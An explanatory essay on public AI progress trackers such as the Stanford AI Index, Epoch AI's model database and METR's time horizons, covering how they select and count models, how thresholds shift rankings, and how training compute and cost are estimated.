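# Public Trackers of AI Progress: How They Are Built, Corrected and Used

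## What AI progress trackers are and who runs them

An AI progress tracker is a recurring public effort to chart how artificial intelligence is changing. Some trackers are long annual reports, while others are databases, rankings, or a single graph with a new point added for each system tested. They exist because the facts are scattered across company announcements, research papers, test logs and investment records, and few people who need the overall picture have time to assemble it. A university institute, three nonprofits, a venture capital firm and two start-ups run the best-known trackers, the earliest of which dates from 2017.

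### What trackers count

Most trackers count or test models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. A training process sets the weights by starting from more or less random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the program's output fits the training data. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are families of models, and each new version can get its own entry in a tracker.

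A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. A developer can release the weights without disclosing anything about the training data or the cost.

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It measures the amount of work, not the speed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which documents a large public database of models, sets the threshold for a "large-scale" model at 10^23 FLOP. A machine that performed a quadrillion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many.

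A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems or faults in real software that need repair, on which testers score models. Because the tasks stay the same, people can compare this year's scores with last year's. These comparisons stop being useful when the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. For example, if the two best models answer 97 and 98 questions out of 100 correctly, luck or a mistake in the answer key could explain the difference, and no later model can beat them by more than two or three questions.

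### Five kinds of tracker

Trackers differ mainly in where their numbers come from and how often those numbers change. Nearly all of them are one of five kinds: annual reports, curated databases, series of measurements that evaluators make themselves, leaderboards or composite indices, and chart pages built on other people's data. Several organisations publish more than one kind, so these labels describe individual trackers better than the organisations behind them.

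The AI Index, an annual report produced by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has tracked the field since 2017 (Lynch, *Inside the AI Index*, 2026). The idea for the Index came from an older project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. A steering committee from academia and industry leads it. The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), came out in April and has nine chapters, which cover topics including research and development, the economy, medicine, education and public opinion. Its staff draw much of the material from outside suppliers, including Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn and McKinsey, and release the raw data behind the charts.

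The State of AI Report is also annual, but it is much more one person's view. Nathan Benaich edits it and publishes it through Air Street Capital, Benaich's own venture capital firm, which backs AI companies. According to Benaich's reference page on the series, *State of AI Report*, the first edition appeared in 2018, Ian Hogarth was co-author until 2022, and Benaich has been the sole author since. The first two editions came out in the middle of the year and those from 2020 to 2025 in October. The report is a slide deck on research, industry, politics and safety. It ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich grades a year later. The ninth edition, *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), contains nine predictions.

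Maintainers update a curated database continually instead of publishing it in editions. They add a row when a model comes out, fill in what they can find about it, and revise old rows when better information turns up. The main example belongs to Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that relies on donors. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its *2022 impact report* dates the organisation's founding to April 2022. The models database now has more than two thousand entries, and anyone can download a copy that Epoch AI refreshes daily.

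Users of that database, who rarely want all two thousand rows, can narrow it to notable models or frontier models. Notable models meet criteria such as a state-of-the-art result or more than 1,000 citations, and frontier models ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. Elsewhere, "frontier model" more loosely means one of the most capable models of its time. Epoch AI also keeps databases on AI chips, computing clusters, data centres and investment, and runs its own tests of new models.

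In a measurement series, the publisher runs the tests and reports its own results on a common scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a donation-funded nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is a model with tools to carry out a task on a computer by itself. METR has charted agents' time horizons since March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR calculates it from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures.

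People often misread that figure. If an agent has a horizon of two hours, the two hours are how long the tasks take a human, which indicates how hard they are. The agent typically finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would, and the figure does not measure how long it can keep working.

METR publishes these measurements when it has them. Its log lists new models on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026, with gaps of one day to just over ten weeks, and omits some releases. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is the latest capability update. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

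Leaderboards rank models against one another, and the order can change from week to week. On Arena, members of the public judge the models. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before the site reveals which models they were, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Wei-Lin Chiang, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Ion Stoica founded the site, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in April 2023. Older sources call it Chatbot Arena or LMArena.

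Arena is now a business that sells evaluations (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). Its founders announced the company in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup*, 2025). Venture capital investors own part of it, and Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led its latest funding round in October 2026 (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena now measures factual accuracy and performance on agents' tasks as well as people's preferences.

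Artificial Analysis ranks models by test results instead of votes. Its Intelligence Index is a composite index, a single number computed from many benchmark scores. According to the company's site, Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded it, and both work from San Francisco. Its early backers include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*, by August 2026 the company had tested more than 500 models and over 100 of the companies that run models for customers. It adds new models to the rankings as they come out.

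Finally, a chart page takes numbers that others have collected and presents them well. The largest publisher of such pages is Our World in Data, a project of the British charity Global Change Data Lab, which covers AI along with many other topics, such as economic inequality and energy. Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser wrote its AI topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, which includes a promise to always indicate the original source of third-party data. Readers need this information because the site lists two separate charts of annual private investment in AI, one labelled CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) and the other NetBase Quid (a data company).

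Our World in Data updates its site continually and lists recent changes in a twice-monthly digest, such as *Economic inequality, AI energy use, Hannah Ritchie's book, and more* (2026). One person can also produce a chart page, as Poleg did with *The Task Horizon*, which plots a single line from METR's results.

| Tracker | Kind | Who runs it | What it charts | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
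| AI Index | Annual report | Stanford HAI | Research, performance, economy, policy, public opinion | Annual publication, begun in 2017 |
| State of AI Report | Annual report | Nathan Benaich and Air Street Capital | Research, industry, politics, safety, predictions | Yearly since 2018, usually in October |
| Epoch AI's databases | Curated database | Epoch AI, a nonprofit | Models, training compute, chips, data centres | Continually; models file refreshed daily |
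| Time horizons | Measurement series | METR, a nonprofit | Length of tasks that AI agents can complete | Irregularly since March 2025 |
| Arena | Leaderboard | Arena, an investor-backed company | Which answers people prefer, plus newer tests | Continually since April 2023 |
| Intelligence Index | Composite index | Artificial Analysis, a company | Combined benchmark scores | As new models come out |
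| Our World in Data's AI pages | Chart page | Global Change Data Lab, a charity | Other organisations' data on AI | Continually |

### How to read a growth chart

Many of the quantities on these charts grow by multiplication, and an ordinary axis makes such growth look sudden even when its rate is constant. Stanford HAI puts the growth of the computing power behind AI models at roughly 3.3 times per year since 2022. At that rate, 100 units become 330 after one year, 1,089 after two, about 3,594 after three and about 11,859 after four. On an ordinary chart 12 centimetres tall, with an axis from 0 to 12,000, the line rises about 3.5 centimetres over the first three years and more than 8 centimetres in the fourth.

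A logarithmic axis spaces its marks by ratio. The distance from 100 to 1,000 is the same as from 1,000 to 10,000, because each is a factor of ten. When the same five numbers are plotted at 4 centimetres per factor of ten, each year's point is 2.07 centimetres above the last, so the points form a straight line.

The algebra takes two lines. If a quantity starts at x0 and multiplies by g each year, then after t years

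x(t) = x0 × g^t

log x(t) = log x0 + t × log g

and the lower equation describes a straight line with slope log g. A steeper line means faster growth. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is itself rising; if it flattens, growth is slowing, even though the quantity may still be adding more units each year than it ever did before. It is easy to forget how much ground such an axis covers. On a logarithmic chart of task lengths, the step from one minute to ten minutes looks just as big as the step from one hour to ten hours.

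Doubling time is a more intuitive way to express the same slope. It is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, and it equals log 2 divided by log g. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives a doubling time of 0.58 years, or about seven months. A doubling time of six months means fourfold growth in a year, and one of four months means eightfold. Small differences in doubling time compound, so after three years a quantity that doubles every six months has grown 64-fold, while one that doubles every four months has grown 512-fold.

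Many charts also show a vertical bar or shaded band around each point. This is a confidence interval, a range that expresses the statistical uncertainty of an estimate. A model that passes 50 of 100 tasks has a measured success rate of 50%, but it would probably score slightly differently on another 100 tasks of the same sort. The usual 95% interval here runs from about 40% to 60%. If testers repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 400 tasks, the interval narrows to about 45% to 55%, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks. The interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for errors from faulty tasks or tasks unlike the work a reader cares about.

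On a logarithmic axis, error bars that look symmetric cover unequal ranges. For a time horizon of two hours with an interval from one hour to four, the bar extends equally far above and below the point, but the upper half spans two hours and the lower half spans one.

### From raw record to policy document

A number in a government report on AI has often passed through several publishers. It starts as a raw record, such as a developer's technical paper, the log of an agent's attempt at a task, or a user's vote. One publisher decides whether to include the model in a collection and estimates what its developer has not disclosed. Evaluators turn attempts into scores, and index-makers combine scores from many tests. The editors of annual reports and chart pages choose from the results, and some add forecasts. All of these publishers have to correct mistakes and maintain their series, often for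 years, while officials and legislators' staff quote whichever version they find.

A single METR evaluation involves around a thousand runs, six for each task. METR's staff check the runs and then use them to calculate a time horizon for the model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and Poleg's chart both take their horizons directly from METR's analysis.

Epoch AI records the training compute of individual models, and Stanford HAI names Epoch AI as one of the suppliers of data for the AI Index. Both Epoch AI and the AI Index count policymakers among their intended readers. When Epoch AI opened its public data hub, it said policymakers were among those who already found its data valuable, and it invited visitors to compare the largest models with the compute thresholds in regulation. *About the State of AI* lists policy briefs among the places that cite the annual State of AI Report.

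## Deciding which AI models to count

Rankings of countries and companies by AI output are counts of models, so they depend on which models are included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the United States 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30, and puts industry's share of the world total above 90%. The underlying list comes from Epoch AI's database. Producing these counts takes five steps: defining what a model is, setting a threshold for including one, searching for candidates, assigning each to an organisation and a country, and adding up the results. At every step except the last, experts could reasonably make different choices and get different totals, and sometimes a different ranking.

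### What qualifies a model

Epoch AI applies two filters, one for entry to the database and a stricter one for the label "notable". Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which gives the rules as they stood in June 2026, has three conditions for entry, and a model must meet all of them:

- reliable documents show that it exists and that it matters to machine learning;
- some part of it learns, so a fixed, hand-written algorithm does not qualify;
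- someone actually trained it, so a purely theoretical description does not qualify.

To be notable, a model then needs to meet any one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- training compute that cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
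- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as any of these, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Several of these criteria need further rules before anyone can apply them. A benchmark is "recognised" if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that presents it as a key result. Where no benchmark exists, Epoch AI accepts other convincing evidence. For example, it treats GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, as state of the art based on a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database.

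The threshold for the cost criterion changes over time. In March 2026 the highest training cost in the database was about $388 million, according to a student audit of the downloadable files (Malik, 2026, *CPSC 573 Final Project*). One per cent of that is about $3.9 million, so the $1 million floor no longer affects which new models qualify. However, only 224 of the 3,237 models had a cost estimate.

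Epoch AI applies both filters to borderline cases. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, has no paper of its own, but Epoch AI includes it because other sources confirm that it existed and its historical importance is undisputed. Epoch AI excludes a theoretical work on the same kind of system, also historically important, because it reports no trained model.

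Trackers must also decide what counts as one model. Developers often release a family of models in several sizes and may also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right. A family of five models might therefore get from one to five entries, depending on how much attention the smaller ones attract.

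### How the criteria have changed

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, lists four criteria for including a model: a state-of-the-art improvement on a recognised benchmark, over 1,000 citations, historical relevance, and significant use. An older Epoch AI landing page lists only the first three, which suggests that significant use was added later, though that page may give a shortened list.

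The February 2024 guide does not include training cost as a criterion, but by October of that year Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed high training cost among the reasons for calling a model notable. The citation threshold also rose from 1,000 to 5,000 at some point. The date is hard to establish because Epoch AI's *Changelog* has only three entries, the last from July 2025, none of which records the change. In November 2026 Epoch AI's main data page still gave the figure as 1,000, so a chart's methods note could cite an official source for either number.

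Both of these changes raise companies' share of the listed models, even if nothing else happens. Few universities can spend millions of dollars on one training run, so the cost criterion mostly admits companies' models. A higher citation threshold removes papers, which are the main way academic models get onto the list.

Epoch AI has also changed its definition of a frontier model. Its data page still gave the top-ten rule in July 2026, but by October Epoch AI had narrowed it to the top five.

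### Four lists from one database

Epoch AI's *Records* gives the size of each list in late November 2026.

| List | Rule | Models | Share of database |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the three conditions for entry | 3,731 | 100% |
| Notable | Meets at least one notability criterion | 1,128 | 30% |
| Large-scale | Known or possible training compute of at least 10^23 FLOP | 521 | 14% |
| Frontier | Top five by training compute at release | 138 | 4% |

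The notable, large-scale and frontier categories overlap only partly. In March 2026 Malik counted 981 notable models and 491 large-scale ones, with only 157 on both lists, so about two-thirds of the large-scale models were not notable. Only 37 of the 137 frontier models were large-scale. Frontier status depends on how a model compares with others of its own time, so a model from 1990 could qualify with very little compute.

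Epoch AI's frontier list had 137 models under the top-ten rule and 138 under the top-five rule, although halving the cut-off should have removed many. Either Epoch AI has not yet rebuilt the list, or it was already compiling the list more strictly than described and changed the description to match.

### Finding the candidates

Curators can apply their inclusion rules only to models they know about. Epoch AI runs an automated weekly search through Google, and its staff add models they find in news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but Epoch AI warns that lesser-known models can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. To find large-scale models, Epoch AI also searched news in fifteen languages other than English.

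A model with a paper in English and press attention is easier to find than one without. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that its selection of models may miss releases from countries that get less coverage, and asks readers to report missing models.

Stanford's 2026 report came out on April 13 with five South Korean models. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT found omissions and asked for another check, and on April 23 it announced that the count would rise to eight, DigitalToday (2026) reported. Five of the eight came from a government programme to develop home-grown models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). There is no reason to think the additions were undeserved. But most ministries do not check the list and complain, so their countries' counts will be less complete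 than South Korea's.

South Korea's corrected total of eight also depends on how variants are counted. Four of the eight models belong to LG AI Research's EXAONE family, and the total would have been five if Epoch AI had counted that family as a single model.

Stanford HAI made the correction by replacing its February 12 copy of the whole database with one from April 22, which changed much more than the South Korean figure.

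| Notable models released in 2025 | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| World total | 95 | 102 |
| From industry alone | 87 (91.6%) | 93 (91.2%) |

A correction that South Korea requested also added nine models to the United States' count. The total for 2024 stayed at 98, but the total for 2025 went from slightly below that to slightly above it. Stanford HAI did not update the accompanying text, so the revised report still states that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024.

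### Who gets the credit

Suppose that the list is settled. Each model still needs an organisation and a country, and both are less obvious than they sound.

The main problem in ranking companies is deciding which names to group together. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research as Google's. Epoch AI merges different names for one organisation but keeps Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind apart. In the full database in March 2026, Malik found 108 models under OpenAI, more than under any other single name. Google DeepMind had 93, Google 79 and DeepMind 43. Those three total 215, so Google leads OpenAI only if its laboratories are counted as part of the company.

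Trackers also need a rule for models built jointly by companies and universities. Epoch AI labels a model an industry–academia collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from each side. Stanford HAI's "over 90%" covers models from industry alone. With the five collaborations included, companies helped build 98 of the 102 models in the revised count, or 96%. The choice makes more difference in earlier years. For 2023, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 51 models from industry, 21 from collaborations, 15 from universities and two from governments. Industry's share that year was 57% without the collaborations and 81% with them, so the rise to 2025 is 34 or 15 percentage points, respectively.

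Slow citations might explain some of that rise, since a university model often becomes notable only once enough other papers have cited it. Stanford HAI warned of this when it found no notable academic models for 2024. But delay cannot explain all of it, because the 2023 figures were just as recent when the 2024 report came out, and they included 15 academic models. Companies may really have pulled ahead, but Epoch AI also introduced the cost criterion in 2024, and no one can separate the two effects using the published totals.

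Under Stanford HAI's stated rule, a model belongs to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can be counted twice. In the first version of the chart, the listed countries added up to 89 models, six fewer than the world total. In the revised version they add up to 107, five more than the total. The countries' combined tally grew by 18 between February and April while the list grew by only seven models, so some models already on the list probably had a country added.

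The counts also probably depart from the stated rule. Under that rule, a paper with even one London author should count for the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet the revised report has 14 models from Google in 2025 and one from the United Kingdom. The counts more likely rely on the country that Epoch AI records for each organisation. Our World in Data uses different wording again in *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), where a system's country is the location of the primary organisation with which its authors are affiliated.

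### Why last year's total keeps changing

Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes how staff add entries almost every day, including older models they have newly identified as notable. Adding entries for a past year after that year's figures have been published is called backfilling. Its effect is clear from comparing successive editions of the AI Index.

| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition, revised |
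|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 51 | 37 |
| 2020 | | 54 | 50 |
| 2022 | | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | | | 102 |

The total for 2024 grew by 61% in about a year. Taking the newest year's figure from each edition gives 89, 61 and 102, a steep fall followed by a steep rise. The latest edition alone gives 119, 98 and 102 for the same three years, a moderate fall and then very little change.

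Comparing counts from different editions can also give a misleading trend for a country. Stanford HAI, working from a single copy of the database, found that releases had fallen in every major region. Yet the 2025 edition has 40 American models for 2024, and the first version of the 2026 edition has 50 for 2025, which looks like 25% growth. Year-to-year comparisons should use one snapshot, though even then, models from the most recent year have had the least time to be added.

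Staff effort also affects the totals. In late 2023, Epoch AI was preparing a drive to add 1,000 more systems and paying outsiders a bounty for finding models it had missed. A jump in the count can therefore come from more thorough cataloguing as well as from new releases.

The model counts for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell between the 2025 and 2026 editions, with the largest drop in 2018. Raising the citation threshold would have this effect, because papers from those years have had time to pass 1,000 citations but often not 5,000. Epoch AI gives no reason, so this is a guess, but I know of no other change in the criteria that fits as well.

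### One list, two thresholds

The invented example below shows how a threshold alone can change which country leads. Countries A and B have eight models between them, including one they built together.

| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 × 10^25 | 300 |
| 2 | A | 2 × 10^24 | 7,200 |
| 3 | A | 6 × 10^22 | 6,100 |
| 4 | A | 3 × 10^22 | 5,400 |
| 5 | B | 8 × 10^24 | 900 |
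| 6 | B | 5 × 10^23 | 1,500 |
| 7 | B | 2 × 10^23 | 2,400 |
| 8 | A and B | 3 × 10^23 | 5,800 |

With a threshold of 5,000 citations, models 2, 3, 4 and 8 qualify, and country A leads by four to one. With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, models 3 and 4 drop out, models 1, 5, 6 and 7 are added, and country B leads by four to three. If the compute threshold is raised to 10^25 FLOP, only model 1 qualifies and A leads again, although the facts about each model are the same in all three counts.

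Which country leads in AI research can depend on how selectively papers are counted. Stanford HAI found that China produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and the United States 9.2%, marginally behind India. Among the 100 most-cited publications of that year, the United States had 50 and China 34. Both counts use the same catalogue of papers. Stanford HAI also found that the gap in the top 100 has been narrowing, with China's count rising from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

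### Papers, patents and country indices

Publications have an advantage over notable models because there are hundreds of thousands of them and software can classify them all by the same rule. But for the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted only English-language work that the catalogue had filed under computer science, so it missed AI research in other languages and some in other fields.

Patent counts favour China much more strongly. In 2023 it had 69.7% of the AI patents granted worldwide, and the United States had 14.2%. Relative to population, South Korea came first, with 17.3 per 100,000 people, and Luxembourg second. Including applications that had not been granted widens China's lead over the United States. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2022, China had about 2.9 times as many granted patents, but about 4.3 times as many when those applications were included. Patent law differs between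 countries, so a granted patent does not represent the same achievement everywhere.

Country indices try to settle the matter by combining such measures into one score. Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool does this for 36 countries and lets users change the weights. The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, groups its indicators under implementation, innovation and investment. The general method is to put every indicator on a common scale, multiply each by a weight, and add the results:

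score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

where the weights w add up to 1. The small index below is invented, but its inputs are Stanford HAI's real figures. On each indicator the leading country gets 100 and the other gets a proportional score.

| Indicator | United States | China | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (revised) | 59 | 35 | 100 | 59.3 |
| Top 100 papers, 2023 | 50 | 34 | 100 | 68.0 |
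| Share of granted patents, 2023 | 14.2% | 69.7% | 20.3 | 100 |

With equal weights, China leads the United States by 75.8 to 73.4. If models get 40% of the weight and the other two indicators get 30% each, the United States leads by 76.1 to 74.1. The choice of indicators can matter even more than the weights. If all publications are counted instead of the top 100 papers, China leads by 86 to 53 with equal weights.

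A weight in an index reflects a judgment about how much a patent matters compared with a model. More data can't supply that judgment, so it is hard to see what would make a weight of 40% right and 33% wrong. An index is useful to someone who has already made the judgment and wants to see what follows from it. When an index is used to decide which country is ahead, the result mostly reflects the opinions of the people who set the weights.

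### Is curation worth it?

The best argument for a curated list is that a complete count would mostly measure how often people upload things, and would give a slightly modified copy of someone else's model as much weight as GPT-4. Stanford HAI reports 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and uploads to the model-sharing site Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. Curators can also recognise breakthroughs that a formula would miss, such as an early neural network that performed worse than its rivals but influenced later ones.

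Epoch AI's curation is also fairly open to inspection, because its database records which criterion each notable model met. In March 2026, Malik found 932 models with a recorded criterion and 793 with notes on that criterion. Users who distrust a criterion can download the file, remove every model that qualified on it, and count again.

A drawback of curation is that users can't easily tell a change in the world from a change in the list. The totals depend on what the curators notice, which languages they read and how they revise their criteria, and users cannot correct for models that nobody found. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. Large gaps between countries seem reliable, since no plausible number of overlooked models would put France ahead of the United States. But users shouldn't rely on small differences, because ten weeks of extra data were enough to switch one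 world total from falling to rising.

A fixed compute threshold would remove much of the judgement, but it would become less selective every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI knew of two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus another 94 that had probably exceeded that threshold. Applying a threshold also requires knowing how much compute each model used. In November 2026 Epoch AI had compute figures, many of which were estimates, for 38% of the models in its database.

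## Estimating what developers do not disclose

Developers reported only some of the compute figures in Epoch AI's database. Staff estimated the rest, along with many parameter counts, dataset sizes and costs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the procedure. If a developer publishes a model's training compute, staff copy the number. Otherwise, they estimate it from what the developer or others have disclosed about the model, its data or its hardware.

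### Counting operations

A model's parameters are almost entirely its weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a language model processes a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then needs a second calculation, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much as the forward calculation, or 4 FLOP, which brings the total to 6:

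training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If a developer trains on the same data several times, each pass adds to the number of tokens processed, but Epoch AI counts only distinct items in the dataset size. A paper that omits the dataset size may still report the tokens processed per step and the number of steps. Multiplying the two gives the total tokens processed, and dividing that total by the number of passes gives the dataset size.

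The formula needs adjusting for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts its training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

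Staff can also calculate a parameter count by adding up the parameters in each layer, but only if the developer has described the model's structure. DeepSeek-V3's published configuration file lists 58 blocks of 256 experts, and each expert has three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. That makes about 654 billion parameters, which fits the reported total of 671 billion once the smaller parts are included.

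### Counting chips and hours

The other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose that a developer runs 3,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and that each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the total is

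3,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At 45% utilisation, the estimate for the same model is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts it above 10^25, a round number that trackers use for counting models and some laws use for regulating them. The estimate crosses this threshold at just under 43% utilisation. At 40%, an extra week of training would also be enough to cross it, so a developer's remark that training took "about three months" is too imprecise to show whether the model is above the threshold.

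Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization range for large runs, which here means 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects some real values, including 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. DeepSeek-V3's utilization works out to about 23%. Someone who knew only its hardware and training time, and assumed 30–50%, would have overestimated its compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

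Peak speed can be uncertain too, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one week of training on one chip but not the numerical precision, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because it then doesn't have to guess the hardware's utilisation. For closed models, it often has to estimate compute from the hardware instead. It knew more about the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than about the model's compute, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days.

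### Inferring compute from test scores

If a developer reveals almost nothing, its model's benchmark scores may be the best evidence left. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then estimates the undisclosed compute by finding where the curve matches the model's score. Staff test this method by holding back some of the scores, and they combine the estimates with anything they know about the developer's hardware.

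An estimate based on benchmark scores gives the compute that a model of ordinary efficiency would have needed to get those scores. A developer with better methods would have needed less. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and still scores well below it, so a curve through Llama's results would overestimate DeepSeek-V3's compute by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency, but outsiders don't know how efficient a secretive developer is.

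Ranking two models by their test scores can give the wrong order for training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 performed better on tasks such as coding.

These estimates are also useless for studying how compute affects performance, since Epoch AI derived the compute from the performance. A column in the database records how staff made each estimate, so users can filter out the ones derived this way.

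### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI gives its records one of three main confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Reported figure, or only utilisation assumed |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | Some important details ambiguous |
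| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

Even the best label, Confident, is too broad to show whether a model with an estimate near a threshold is above or below it. The run with 3,000 chips would be Confident at either 40% or 45% utilisation, and its interval would extend well beyond 10^25 on both sides. The top of a Speculative interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. GPT-4 has this label because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time, yet Epoch AI also names it as the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's charts mark Speculative points with a small question mark.

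One label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together, and it describes whichever is least certain. A model with well-documented compute can be labeled "Speculative" because of its parameter count. According to its changelog, Epoch AI gave the labels numerical meanings only in June 2024. Before that, "Likely" meant that staff had most of the key information but had made some assumptions, so the numerical intervals don't apply to older copies of the data.

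### From compute to cost and emissions

The simplest way to estimate training cost is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. The 3,000 chips running for 90 days use 6.48 million chip-hours, which cost about $13 million at $2 an hour and $19 million at $3. The 2024 AI Index used this method with cloud rental prices for the cost estimates it made with Epoch AI, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Epoch AI's own cost trend instead spreads the hardware's purchase price over the period of use.

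Neither approach gives the full cost of developing a model. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run (the main stage of training, on general data) and $4 million for data processing. At Writer, a company that builds AI for businesses, compute accounted for $6 million of a $7–8 million total. Estimating the cost of the final run and scaling it up by the same factor for both companies would give a badly wrong total for at least one of them.

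For power, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their rated power and then allows for the rest of the server and for cooling. With Epoch AI's 2025 factors, 3,000 chips of 700 watts each draw

3,000 × 700 × 1.82 × 1.08 = 4.1 million watts

Over 90 days that comes to about 8.9 million kilowatt-hours. If the electricity supply emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, training produces roughly 3,600 tons, compared with about 900 on a cleaner supply that emits 0.1 kilograms.

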